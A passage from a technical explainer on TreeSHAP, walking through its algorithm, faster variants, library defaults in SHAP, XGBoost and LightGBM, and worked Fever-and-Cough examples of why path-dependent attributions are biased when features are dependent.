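For the leaf with value 90, the list starts as (1). Adding Cough, with $z = 1/2$ and $o = 1$, turns it into (1/4, 1/2), and adding Fever with the same fractions turns it into (1/12, 1/6, 1/3). To find Fever's credit, UNWIND removes Fever and restores (1/4, 1/2), which sums to 3/4. Fever gets 90 × (1 − 1/2) × 3/4 = 33.75 points from this leaf. Cough gets the same amount because its fractions are the same.

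The leaf with value 10 also contributes, even though the patient does not end up there, because it is part of the average while Fever is unknown. Its path requires Fever to be absent, so Fever's $o$ is 0 and Fever's credit is 10 × (0 − 1/2) × 3/4 = −3.75. Removing Cough leaves the list (1/4, 0), so Cough's credit is 10 × (1 − 1/2) × 1/4 = 1.25. The leaf without Cough has value 0 and contributes nothing. The totals are 30 for Fever and 35 for Cough, which match the Shapley formula.

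The algorithm also uses UNWIND while descending the tree, when a path tests the same feature twice. For instance, a path may test whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees and later whether it is above 39. Temperature must remain a single player in the game, so the algorithm removes its earlier entry, multiplies the old and new fractions together, and adds the feature again.

Each UNWIND takes steps proportional to the path length, which is at most $D$, and each leaf needs one UNWIND for each of at most $D$ features. That makes about $D^2$ steps per leaf and $TLD^2$ for the ensemble. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 1,024 leaves each, and 100 features, $TL2^M$ is about $10^{36}$ and $TLD^2$ is about $10^8$. The algorithm needs memory of order $D^2 + M$.

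Lundberg and colleagues call the result exact. Algorithm 2 does return the exact Shapley values of the function that Algorithm 1 computes. Without sampling, it gives the same numbers as running Algorithm 1 on every coalition and applying the Shapley formula. But that function is generally neither the conditional nor the marginal value function.

### Faster versions

Several later algorithms compute the same numbers in less time, some by reorganizing the work without changing the mathematics. GPUTreeSHAP splits the calculation into separate root-to-leaf paths and runs them in parallel on a graphics processor. The first version of *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) is about 1.5 times as fast as the original and uses the same amount of memory. The second is two to three times as fast because it computes in advance everything that does not depend on the case being explained, which suits a company that keeps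 one model and explains new cases every day.

Linear TreeShap, from 2022, replaces the list of weights with a polynomial. In the first Fever and Cough tree, the leaf with value 80 has the polynomial

$$(1+2y)(1+2y) = 1 + 4y + 4y^2$$

with one bracket per feature and the factor $q = 2$ in each. The coefficient of $y^k$ adds up the products of the factors over all coalitions of size $k$. Multiplying by a bracket does the work of EXTEND, and dividing by one does the work of UNWIND. Dividing out Cough leaves $1 + 2y$. With two features, each of the two remaining coalitions has a Shapley weight of 1/2, so Cough gets 20 × (2 − 1) × (1/2 + 2/2) = 30, as before. The gain in speed comes from adding up the polynomials of many leaves before applying the Shapley weights, so that the algorithm does this once per branch and not once per leaf.

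The division is prone to numerical error, however. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, traced the problem to an ill-conditioned matrix, one that greatly amplifies rounding errors. They measured errors up to $10^{15}$ times as large as those of their alternative, TreeGrad-Shap.

TreeGrad-Shap and two other methods from 2026 replace the sum over coalition sizes with an integral. Suppose we toss a coin for every other feature on the path, and treat it as known with probability $t$. This concerns only which features are known and assumes nothing about the data. Averaging the feature's contribution over all $t$ between 0 and 1 reproduces the Shapley weights, so that a leaf contributes

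$$\phi_{i,\ell} = c_\ell \,\frac{n_\ell}{n}\,(q_{i,\ell} - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - t + t\,q_{j,\ell})\, dt$$

For the leaf with value 80, this is 20 × (2 − 1) × ∫(1 + t) dt = 20 × 1.5 = 30 again. The function under the integral is a low-degree polynomial, so Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, can integrate it exactly from its values at a few specific points. A path with ten different features needs five points.

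*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) always evaluates the integral at eight points, which in the paper's experiments was enough to reach the limit of single-precision arithmetic even for very deep trees. On twelve XGBoost models, it ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as the existing TreeSHAP code on a CPU, with a median of 3.84. On a GPU, it ran 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeSHAP. Mohammadi and colleagues evaluate the same integral at the same kind of points, but first calculate how many they need for a chosen accuracy.

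The running times for explaining one case, which for the older algorithms come from Wettenstein and colleagues, are as follows:

| Algorithm | Order of running time | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | $TLD^2$ | |
| GPUTreeSHAP | $TLD^2$ | parallel |
| Fast TreeSHAP, version 1 | $TLD^2$ | smaller constant |
| Fast TreeSHAP, version 2 | $TLD$ | preparation grows exponentially with $D$ |
| Linear TreeShap | $TLD$ | numerically unstable |
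| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | $TL$ | eight fixed points |
| QuadraSHAP | $TLD$ | fewer steps if the user accepts a small error |

None of these changes affects $v(S)$. Li and colleagues, Wettenstein and colleagues, and Mohammadi and colleagues all weight the branches by cover ratios, as Algorithm 1 does. If $v(S)$ is wrong for a coalition, the faster algorithms compute the same wrong Shapley value. Li and colleagues call $v(S)$ a "convenient approximation" of the conditional distribution, and Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that it can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

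Numerical error is separate from the bias. Wettenstein and colleagues trained progressively deeper trees on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and found that the original TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32, while their method remained stable. They measured the error by checking whether the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output, and the SHAP library runs the same kind of check by default. This check is good at finding rounding errors but cannot find the bias. When every feature is known, $v(S)$ is the prediction itself, and when none is known, it is the mean of the leaf values weighted by their covers. Both values are correct however strongly the features depend on each other, so the attributions have the correct total even when it is wrongly divided among the features.

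Mohammadi and colleagues state that their accuracy guarantee applies to a specified game and covers only numerical integration error. Their method can also compute marginal values from a background sample, but the user has to select a different value function.

### What the software does by default

In the SHAP library, the `feature_perturbation` setting of `TreeExplainer` has defaulted to "auto" since version 0.47. With this default, the library runs interventional TreeSHAP if the user supplies a background sample and path-dependent TreeSHAP otherwise. So two analysts who explain the same model with otherwise identical code can compute different quantities if only one of them supplies a background sample.

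The output being explained can also determine which version of TreeSHAP to use. For a binary XGBoost classifier, the SHAP library explains the log odds by default. Explaining the predicted probability requires interventional TreeSHAP, because the path-dependent version does not support that output.

XGBoost computes attributions itself when a user calls its prediction function with `pred_contribs=True`. It takes no background sample and returns path-dependent values. According to XGBoost's release notes of June 17, 2026, it has used Quadrature-TreeSHAP since version 3.3.0 for greater speed and numerical stability. The notes for version 3.4.0, from August, list an extended depth range on GPUs. XGBoost's current guide to these functions, *Prediction*, calls the results "exact TreeSHAP feature attributions", in the sense of "exact" described above. The `approx_contribs` option switches to an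 approximate method on CPUs.

The change also affects users of the SHAP library. When they request path-dependent values for an XGBoost model, the library calls XGBoost's own code and returns its output. Updating XGBoost therefore speeds up their explanations without changing the quantity computed.

LightGBM, another widely used boosting library, also has TreeSHAP built in. SHAP's worked example *Census income classification with LightGBM* notes that this implementation needs no background sample because it infers the background from the coverage of the trees. It is therefore path-dependent too. The default mode of shapiq, a library for Shapley values and feature interactions, is also path-dependent and likewise uses Quadrature-TreeSHAP. To get marginal values, a shapiq user has to select the interventional mode and provide a reference dataset.

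Older papers appear to contradict each other about the SHAP library's default. The 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues describes tree traversal, the path-dependent method, as the default, with an option that enforces independence between features. SHAP's documentation for a later release gives "interventional" as the default, but adds that the path-dependent method applies when the user provides no data. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) correctly states that the interventional algorithm runs by default whenever the user provides a reference dataset. If a study reports only that it used `TreeExplainer` with default settings, readers can't tell which value function it used without also knowing whether it provided a reference dataset and, for older work, which version of the library it used.

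## Why do those numbers go wrong when features are dependent?

The learner counts the training examples at each node once, while it builds the tree, so the cover ratios stay the same whatever we know about a patient. But conditional probabilities can change with what we know. If most patients who cough also have a fever, learning that a patient coughs makes a fever more likely. Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't account for this whenever the tree tests for Fever before Cough, because it has already applied the Fever ratio by the time it reaches the Cough test.

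### The dropped condition

Take one leaf, and let $A_1, \dots, A_K$ be the test outcomes that lead to it from the root down, such as "has Fever" followed by "has Cough". A patient reaches the leaf only if all of these outcomes occur. The chain rule of probability, which *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* applies to this problem, splits the leaf's conditional probability into one factor per test:

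$$P(\text{leaf} \mid X_S = x_S) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(A_k \mid A_1, \dots, A_{k-1},\, X_S = x_S)$$

This holds for any distribution. The conditional value function is the sum of the leaf values weighted by these probabilities, so an algorithm that computed every factor correctly would also compute $v(S)$ correctly.

If a test is on a known feature, we already know its outcome. The factor is 1 if the case satisfies the test. If it does not, the case cannot reach the leaf, and the leaf's weight is 0. TreeSHAP handles these tests correctly. If the test is on an unknown feature, the algorithm makes a replacement:

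$$P(A_k \mid A_1, \dots, A_{k-1},\, X_S = x_S) \;\longrightarrow\; P(A_k \mid A_1, \dots, A_{k-1}) \approx \frac{\text{cover of the child}}{\text{cover of the parent}}$$

TreeSHAP still conditions on the outcomes of earlier tests but drops the condition $X_S = x_S$. This is valid only if, among the cases that reach the node, the known features carry no further information about the outcome of the node's test.

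Papers describe this assumption in slightly different ways. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* says the algorithm treats the feature at each split as independent of all the others. That is stronger than necessary, because a cover ratio reflects any dependence on the features tested further up the path. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2022) describes the assumption as a "Markov property" along the path. That term usually means that only the most recent step matters, whereas a cover ratio depends on all the earlier steps.

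A worked example in the same paper makes the difference visible. Of 335 training examples, 202 satisfy $X_1 \le 0.305$ at the root. Of these, 97 satisfy $X_2 > -0.048$ at the next node, and 51 of the 97 satisfy $X_1 \le -0.536$ at the one after that. If $X_2$ is known and $X_1$ is not, the algorithm gives the leaf a weight of

$$\frac{202}{335} \times 1 \times \frac{51}{97}$$

Amoukou and colleagues write the last factor as the probability of $X_1 \le -0.536$ given $X_2 > -0.048$. But the 97 examples have also passed the test at the root, so the ratio is conditional on every earlier outcome on the path, including the outcome for the known feature $X_2$.

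In TreeSHAP, a known feature affects the weights only below the node that tests it, and only through which side of the threshold its value falls on. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* gives an example where both limits apply at the same node. A tree tests $X_1 < 0$, then $X_2 < 1$, then $X_4 < 3$, and we know that $X_1 = -2$ and $X_4 = 0$. At the middle node, the exact calculation needs $P(X_2 < 1 \mid X_1 = -2, X_4 = 0)$, but TreeSHAP uses $P(X_2 < 1 \mid X_1 < 0)$. It ignores $X_4$, which the tree tests further down, and uses only the sign of $X_1$.

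Even when the tree tests the features in a convenient order, the result can be wrong because a split ignores how far a value is from the threshold. Suppose a tree first tests whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees, and then tests for Cough among those above. Half of these patients have a mild fever, and 60% of that half cough. The other half have a high fever, and 90% of them cough. The cover ratio for Cough is then 75%, and the algorithm uses it even for a patient with a high fever, for whom the correct conditional probability is 90%.

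A participant in *TreeSHAP for conditional expectations of variable subsets*, an online discussion about the R package shapr, describes the same problem geometrically. If a leaf is "elongated" along a known feature, it contains training examples far from the case being explained, and the algorithm counts them the same as nearby ones. The participant was not sure how often this matters in practice, but said it is easy to construct trees where it does.

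### Fever and Cough as dependent symptoms

In this example, the patient again has both symptoms, and the tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both and 0 for everyone else. As with the model that never uses Fever, the symptoms agree with probability 0.9, so out of 400 patients, 180 have both, 180 have neither, 20 have only Fever and 20 have only Cough.

The tree tests for Fever first. The branch to the Cough node has a cover ratio of 200/400 = 0.5, and the branch from there to the leaf with value 80 has a ratio of 180/200 = 0.9. The algorithm calculates the four values of $v(S)$ as follows:

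- With nothing known, it applies both ratios: 80 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36.
- With Fever known, it goes straight to the Cough node and applies only the ratio there: 80 × 0.9 = 72.
- With Cough known, it applies the Fever ratio at the root and then follows the patient to the leaf: 80 × 0.5 = 40.
- With both known, it returns the prediction, 80.

The third value is the one that the dropped condition affects. Of the 200 patients who cough, 180 have a fever, so the conditional expectation given Cough is 80 × 0.9 = 72. The algorithm uses the share of all patients who have a fever. The table compares its results with the two exact value functions, and adds the results for a tree that makes the same predictions but tests for Cough first:

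| Known features | Conditional | Marginal | Path-dependent, Fever first | Path-dependent, Cough first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Fever | 72 | 40 | 72 | 40 |
| Cough | 72 | 40 | 40 | 72 |
| Fever and Cough | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The data and the model treat the symptoms alike, so any correct method must divide the 44 points between the average output and the prediction equally. Both exact value functions do this:

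$$\text{conditional: } \phi_{\text{Fever}} = \phi_{\text{Cough}} = \tfrac12[(72-36)+(80-72)] = 22$$

$$\text{marginal: } \phi_{\text{Fever}} = \phi_{\text{Cough}} = \tfrac12[(40-36)+(80-40)] = 22$$

For the tree that tests for Fever first, path-dependent TreeSHAP returns

$$\phi_{\text{Fever}} = \tfrac12[(72-36)+(80-40)] = 38, \qquad \phi_{\text{Cough}} = \tfrac12[(40-36)+(80-72)] = 6$$

Fever gets more than six times as much credit as Cough. The attributions still add up to 44, so checking their sum does not reveal the error. The two targets agree here, so the bias is +16 for Fever and −16 for Cough whichever target we choose. We therefore cannot explain the difference by saying that the algorithm measures the other target.

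In the tree that tests for Cough first, the credit is reversed, with 38 points for Cough and 6 for Fever. Splitting on either symptom at the root reduces the variance equally, so a tie-break decides which one appears to be the main cause of the prediction. As with Saabas's method, the errors would cancel if half the trees in an ensemble used each order, but greedy learners do not guarantee this balance.

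The order in which a tree tests the features can even change the sign of an attribution. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) constructs two trees that predict 10 if two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Of 2,500 data points, 500 are low on both features, 1,500 are high on both, and 250 fall into each of the two mixed combinations. For a case that is low on both, the marginal Shapley value of the first feature is 1.5. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives 4.25 if the tree tests this feature first and −1.25 if it tests the other one first. The feature therefore appears to raise the prediction in one tree and lower it in the other, although both trees make the same prediction for every possible input.

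The algorithm therefore violates implementation invariance, which *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* also proves. Liu and colleagues show that more data does not necessarily remove the discrepancy.

### Too little conditioning or too much

In the table above, each path-dependent column matches the conditional function for one symptom and the marginal function for the other. If the tree tests for Fever first, the value for Fever is the conditional one and the value for Cough is the marginal one. The Shapley formula then combines the two values as if they came from the same value function.

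Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, take the marginal expectation as the ideal, so they identify a different error. In their example, a tree tests $f_1 < 4$ and then $f_2 < 3$, and $f_1$ is known but $f_2$ is not. The marginal expectation requires the share of all rows that have $f_2 < 3$. The cover ratio at the second node gives that share only among rows with $f_1 < 4$, which differs if the two features are correlated. Cover ratios therefore condition on too much to give the marginal expectation and too little to give the conditional one.

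The same paper presents an algorithm, WOODELF, that shows what the cover ratios assume about the population. It computes marginal and path-dependent values with one procedure, and only the source of its frequencies differs. For marginal values, it counts how often each combination of passed and failed tests along a path occurs in the background sample. For path-dependent values, it multiplies cover ratios, as though the outcomes of the tests were independent. For the path to the leaf with value 80, with Fever tested first, this gives:

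| Patients | In the data | Implied by the cover ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and Cough | 180 | 400 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 180 |
| Fever only | 20 | 400 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 20 |
| Cough only | 20 | 400 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 180 |
| Neither | 180 | 400 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 20 |

The 0.9 comes from patients with Fever, but the algorithm applies it to everyone. This creates an imaginary population in which 180 patients cough without a fever, when only 20 really do. The Shapley values of 38 and 6 are correct for that imaginary population.

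A larger tree may not match any single population of this kind. If the tree also tested for Cough among patients without Fever, the cover ratio on that side would be 0.1. The leaves there would imply that one patient in ten coughs, while the leaves on the other side would imply nine in ten.

Recent papers still describe path-dependent values as conditional ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the underlying value function "the empirical conditional expectation along training-time tree splits". *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) says the values reflect "the conditional distribution as represented inside the fitted trees". The reference to the trees matters because the empirical conditional expectation given Cough among the 400 patients is 72, but the algorithm returns either 72 or 40 depending on which test is at the root. It is also misleading to call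 these values "true to the data", as the second paper roughly does, because two trees with the same data and the same predictions can rank the features in opposite orders.

### A counterexample with six data points

An appendix to *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* uses an even smaller dataset to refute the claim that Algorithm 1 computes the conditional expectation. Two binary features take the values (0, 0) twice, (0, 1) once, (1, 0) once and (1, 1) twice. The tree tests $X_1$ at the root and $X_2$ on both sides, so it has four leaves. Suppose we know only that $X_2 = 0$. Three data points fit, and two of them have $X_1 = 0$. The correct expectation is therefore

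$$\tfrac23 F(0,0) + \tfrac13 F(1,0)$$

where $F$ is the tree's prediction. The algorithm reaches the root, finds that $X_1$ is unknown, and gives each branch a weight of 3/6. It returns

$$\tfrac12 F(0,0) + \tfrac12 F(1,0)$$

This is the same problem as in the Fever and Cough example, and here the features agree two-thirds of the time. The failure occurs for any function $F$ with different values at (0, 0) and (1, 0), so it does not depend on a special choice of leaf values.

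The paper's diagnosis is that the algorithm "does not normalize expectation by the probability of the condition". This does not mean that the weights fail to add up to 1, which they always do. What is missing is the step from a prior to a posterior probability in Bayes' rule:

$$P(X_1 = 0 \mid X_2 = 0) = P(X_1 = 0)\,\frac{P(X_2 = 0 \mid X_1 = 0)}{P(X_2 = 0)} = \frac12 \times \frac{2/3}{1/2} = \frac23$$

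The algorithm stops at the prior, $P(X_1 = 0) = 1/2$.

A participant in *TreeSHAP for conditional expectations of variable subsets* also describes the error as division by the wrong number. In the tree that tests for Fever first, 45% of all patients reach the leaf with value 80. To find the leaf's probability given Cough, we should divide 0.45 by the share of all patients who cough, 0.5, which gives 0.9. The algorithm instead replaces the factor for the known feature with 1. This in effect divides 0.45 by the share of Fever patients who cough, 0.9, which gives 0.5.

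In the six-point example, the tree contains enough information to compute the correct answer. Its leaves have covers 2, 1, 1 and 2, and comparing the two leaves with $X_2 = 0$ gives 2/3 and 1/3, but the algorithm doesn't make this comparison. The Fever and Cough tree never tests for Cough among patients without Fever. Its covers show that 200 patients have no fever but not how many of them cough, so no method that uses only the stored counts could recover the 0.9.

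The error first came to attention outside the research literature. A textbook on interpretable machine learning had stated that TreeSHAP "correctly estimates the Shapley values when features are dependent". A reader objected in *TreeSHAP is not exact*, an online discussion that the six-point paper cites. The reader had trained a single XGBoost tree on data with two features. Swapping the features' names changed neither the distribution nor the predictions, so the two should have received equal credit, but TreeSHAP gave them different amounts.

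Another participant replied that Algorithm 1 is the procedure Jerome Friedman published in 2001 for computing partial dependence, which is the marginal value function, and that it equals the conditional expectation only if the features are independent. The participant is right about the procedure's origin, but it only approximates partial dependence. Liu and colleagues point out that it makes the same approximation as TreeSHAP. In the Fever and Cough tree, it would return 72 for Fever, but the true partial dependence is 40.

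Lundberg conceded in the discussion that features are never independent in practice. He argued that breaking the dependence between them can still be right for causal reasons, citing the paper by Janzing and his co-authors. This argument supports the marginal value function, and so interventional TreeSHAP. It does not justify the path-dependent version, which computes neither the marginal nor the conditional value function when features are dependent.

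### Longer paths

With only two features, each value of $v(S)$ in the example matches the exact conditional function, the exact marginal function, or both. On longer paths, many values match neither. A cover ratio does not account for known features that the tree tests further down, so the algorithm meets the conditional standard only if all the known features come before the unknown ones on the path. Even then, it uses only which side of each threshold the known values fall on, not the values themselves. It meets the marginal standard if all the known features come after the unknown ones.

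A path that tests ten different features has 1,024 coalitions. Only eleven consist of the features at the top of the path, and only eleven consist of those at the bottom, counting the empty and full coalitions in both groups. For any other coalition, at least one ratio ignores a known feature and at least one, possibly the same one, depends on a known feature. The effect depends on how strongly the features are related, and the errors can partly cancel.

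In the leaf from Amoukou and colleagues, the tree tests the unknown feature $X_1$ twice, with a test of the known feature $X_2$ in between. The leaf's weight is the product of two fractions. The first, 202/335, is the fraction of all training examples that pass the first $X_1$ test. The second, 51/97, is the fraction that pass the second $X_1$ test among the examples that reach it, all of which have $X_2 > -0.048$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are dependent, this product generally equals neither the overall probability that $X_1 \le -0.536$ nor the probability given the known side of the $X_2$ split.

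### Why independence removes the error

If all features are independent, the known features carry no information about the unknown ones. In the chain rule, the outcome of a test on an unknown feature then depends only on earlier tests of that same feature. For example, a temperature above 39 degrees is more likely once we know that it is above 38, whether or not the patient coughs. The algorithm can therefore drop the condition $X_S = x_S$ without changing the result. It also makes no difference that the cover ratio includes earlier outcomes for known features, while the marginal function would leave them out. The algorithm therefore agrees with both exact functions, apart from sampling error.

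We can follow the change from independence to dependence in the Fever and Cough tree. If the symptoms agree with probability $a$ and the tree tests for Fever first, the same calculation gives

$$\phi_{\text{Fever}} = 20 + 20a, \qquad \phi_{\text{Cough}} = 60 - 60a$$

while the exact value of each symptom, conditional or marginal, is $40 - 20a$. The error for Fever is $40a - 20$, and the error for Cough is the same size with the opposite sign:

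| Probability that the symptoms agree | Exact value of each | Fever, path-dependent | Cough, path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 | 22 | 54 |
| 0.5 (independent) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 26 | 34 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 38 | 6 |

The feature at the root can get too little credit as well as too much. Fever gets too little when the symptoms tend to exclude each other, as in the first row. So we cannot correct the values just by reducing the credit of features near the top.

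With a finite sample, some error remains even when the features are independent. A participant in *TreeSHAP is not exact* mentioned such a mismatch between the algorithm and a brute-force calculation. The likely reason is that each cover ratio uses only the examples that reach its node, which can be few in the lower parts of a tree. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for a similar finding in their simulations. The error is mostly random and shrinks as more examples reach each node.

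The algorithm can miss the conditional target even when every pair of features is independent. In the earlier example of two coin flips and a third feature that records whether they differ, a tree might predict 80 if both flips are heads and 0 otherwise. Knowing only that the flips match raises the chance of two heads from 1/4 to 1/2, and the expected prediction from 20 to 40. The algorithm still gives 20, because the tree never tests the third feature.

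For the marginal target, however, dependence causes no error if each tree tests only one feature. Each cover ratio is then conditional only on earlier tests of that feature, so the path-dependent values equal the marginal values computed with the training data as the background sample. This holds for boosted ensembles of single-split trees, no matter how strongly their features are related.

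## Would unlimited data remove the error?

Unlimited data would not remove the error, because more data makes the cover ratios more precise without changing what they estimate. In the tree that tests for Fever and then for Cough, with symptoms that agree with probability 0.9, the ratio at the Cough node estimates the share of Fever patients who cough. Its standard error is about 0.02 with 200 such patients and 0.002 with 20,000. The attributions therefore converge to 38 points for Fever and 6 for Cough, but the correct value for each symptom is 22 under both the conditional and the marginal value function.

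The deeper trees that larger datasets allow do not help here. If we add a Cough test for the patients without Fever, both of its leaves have the value 0, so $v(S)$ stays the same for every coalition.

### The game that TreeSHAP solves

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives the quantity that path-dependent TreeSHAP computes a definition of its own, the TreeSHAP game. Let $T$ be a tree and $D$ the training examples that reach its root. If $T$ is a single leaf, $v_{\text{tree}}(S;T)$ is the value of that leaf for every coalition. Otherwise the root tests some feature $i$ and sends the examples $D_L$ to the left subtree $T_L$ and $D_R$ to the right subtree $T_R$. Then

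$$v_{\text{tree}}(S;T) = \begin{cases} v_{\text{tree}}(S;T_L) & \text{if } i \in S \text{ and the case goes left} \\ v_{\text{tree}}(S;T_R) & \text{if } i \in S \text{ and the case goes right} \\ \frac{|D_L|}{|D|}\,v_{\text{tree}}(S;T_L) + \frac{|D_R|}{|D|}\,v_{\text{tree}}(S;T_R) & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

The game for an ensemble is the sum of the games for its trees. This is Algorithm 1 written as a recursion, so TreeSHAP computes the game's exact Shapley values.

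The conditional and marginal value functions depend on the model's function $f$ and the distribution of the features, whereas the TreeSHAP game depends on the tree $T$, a particular arrangement of tests that computes $f$. As the data grow, the fraction $|D_L|/|D|$ converges to the probability that a case at a given node goes left, but the game still depends on how the tests are arranged. Two trees that compute the same function can therefore define different games, even with unlimited data.

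### Two trees that ignore Fever

The model that predicts 80 for patients with Cough and 0 for everyone else is an example. For a patient with both symptoms, its conditional Shapley values are 16 for Fever and 24 for Cough, while its marginal values are 0 for Fever and 40 for Cough.

The simplest tree for this model splits only on Cough. Its $v(S)$ is 40 when $S$ excludes Cough and 80 when $S$ includes it, so path-dependent TreeSHAP returns the marginal answer.

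A second tree tests for Fever at the root and then for Cough on both sides. It makes the same prediction for every possible patient. Among the patients with Fever, 90% cough, and among the others 10% do, so the algorithm calculates:

- With nothing known, 80 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 40.
- With Fever known, 80 × 0.9 = 72.
- With Cough known, 80 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.5 = 80.
- With both known, 80.

The Shapley values are now

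$$\phi_{\text{Fever}} = \tfrac12[(72-40)+(80-80)] = 16, \qquad \phi_{\text{Cough}} = \tfrac12[(80-40)+(80-72)] = 24$$

which is the conditional answer. The match is a lucky one. Fever is at the root, so the algorithm handles the coalition of Fever alone correctly. When only Cough is known, the tree predicts 80 on both sides of the Fever test, so the wrong weights do no harm.

The cover ratios in this example already equal the true probabilities, so more data would not change either result. Each tree's result matches one target and differs from the other by 16 points per feature.

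A greedy learner that compares both features would choose Cough for the root, because that split leaves no variance. But random forests restrict the choice of features. If a forest considers only one randomly selected feature at each split, about half its trees will start with Fever. The averages are then 8 points for Fever and 32 for Cough, halfway between the two targets.

### Can training settle which tree to explain?

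One could reply that only one tree matters in practice, the one that the learner actually selects. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* answers this reply with an example in which two trees are almost equally good candidates. Two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, range from −1 to 1, and their signs divide the square into quarters:

| Quarter | Share of the data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
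| $X_1 < 0$, $X_2 < 0$ | 0.33 | 2.03 |
| $X_1 > 0$, $X_2 < 0$ | 0.01 | 2.03 |
| $X_1 < 0$, $X_2 > 0$ | 0.27 | 1 |
| $X_1 > 0$, $X_2 > 0$ | 0.39 | 2 |

The first tree tests $X_2$ at the root and tests $X_1$ only where $X_2$ is positive. The second tests $X_1$ at the root and then $X_2$ in both branches. Both compute the function in the table.

A case in the third row has a prediction of 1, compared with an average of 1.740. In the first tree, knowing only $X_1$ gives 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.350, and knowing only $X_2$ gives (0.27 × 1 + 0.39 × 2)/0.66 = 1.591. In the second tree, the corresponding values are (0.33 × 2.03 + 0.27 × 1)/0.60 = 1.567 and 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.400. The resulting Shapley values are below, with the two correct answers. The conditional row assumes that the data are spread evenly within each quarter.

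| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, $X_2$ at the root | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| TreeSHAP, $X_1$ at the root | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional | −0.382 | −0.358 |

The two trees rank the features in opposite orders for every case in this quarter, so the top feature differs for at least 27% of the data, according to the paper. The paper's ranking uses signed values, which put $X_2$ first in the first tree and $X_1$ first in the second. Ranking by absolute value swaps the top feature in each tree, so the two trees still disagree.

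Splitting on $X_1$ or $X_2$ at the root reduces the variance of the outcome by almost the same amount, from 0.203 to 0.1576 for $X_1$ and to 0.1595 for $X_2$. The Gini impurity, another common measure, is also almost the same for both splits. In a modest sample, chance could therefore put either feature at the root. A few training examples may determine which tree is selected as best, and therefore which feature ranks highest in the explanation.

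With unlimited data, even a difference of 0.002 in variance would be enough for the learner to always start with $X_1$. The resulting tree would be the better choice for prediction, but TreeSHAP would still rank the features wrongly, giving the larger attribution to $X_2$ when both correct answers give it to $X_1$.

Larger samples also don't always select one tree. If the prediction for negative $X_2$ were about 2.0365 instead of 2.03, the two splits would reduce the variance equally, and TreeSHAP would still rank the features in opposite orders in the two trees. The feature at the root would then depend on chance, however large the sample, as it does for Fever and Cough.

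The same paper examines a modified TreeSHAP that leaves a tree out of the calculation when it meets a test on an unknown feature, instead of averaging over the branches. This version also violates implementation invariance.

### A proof that the estimate need not converge

Liu and colleagues state the problem as a formal result about marginal Shapley values, their Proposition 3.1. It says that there are a distribution, a case $x'$ and two different trees $A$ and $B$ with the following properties:

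1. The trees make the same prediction for every input, but path-dependent TreeSHAP gives some feature $k$ different values $\hat\phi_k^A(x')$ and $\hat\phi_k^B(x')$.
2. As the number $n$ of examples behind the cover ratios grows, the estimate for tree $A$ stays away from the true marginal value $\phi_k(x')$:

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \bigl|\hat\phi_k^A(x') - \phi_k(x')\bigr| > 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

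The proof uses the pair of trees that predict 10 when two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. The first part holds because the two trees give conflicting values for the first feature, 4.25 and −1.25.

For the second part, take tree $A$, which tests the first feature at the root. By the law of large numbers, the share of examples in each leaf converges to the leaf's probability, which is 0.2 if both features are low, 0.6 if both are high and 0.1 for each mixed combination. If only the first feature is known, and it is low, the algorithm's value therefore converges to

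$$\frac{0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-5)}{0.2 + 0.1} = 5$$

The marginal function instead uses the overall probability of 0.3 that the second feature is low, which gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5. The algorithm's other three values converge to the correct marginal ones: 7 with nothing known, −0.5 with only the second feature known, and 10 with both known. The attribution of the first feature therefore converges to

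$$\tfrac12[(5-7)+(10-(-0.5))] = 4.25$$

Replacing the 5 with −0.5 gives the true marginal value, 1.5. The error of 2.75 remains however many examples we add.

Liu and colleagues prove the result only for the marginal target, but their example also works for the conditional one. The two features are interchangeable in the model and the data, so each must receive half of the difference between the average of 7 and the prediction of 10. The conditional value is therefore also 1.5.

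A theorem in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* explains more generally why the limits differ. Extending every split of a tree across the whole input space produces a grid, and both marginal Shapley values and TreeSHAP's values are constant within each cell. The marginal values are weighted sums of the cells' probabilities, whereas TreeSHAP's can contain ratios of leaf probabilities. In the tree that predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms, the marginal value of knowing Fever requires the share of all patients who cough, 0.45 + 0.05. The 0.05 are patients who cough without Fever, and they share a leaf with everyone else who has no Fever. TreeSHAP uses 0.45/0.5 instead. More data makes each leaf probability more accurate, but TreeSHAP still uses this ratio where the marginal value requires the sum.

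Conditional values can vary even within a cell. For example, a mild and a high fever on the same side of a threshold can have different conditional values.

### Is the tree's structure part of the explanation?

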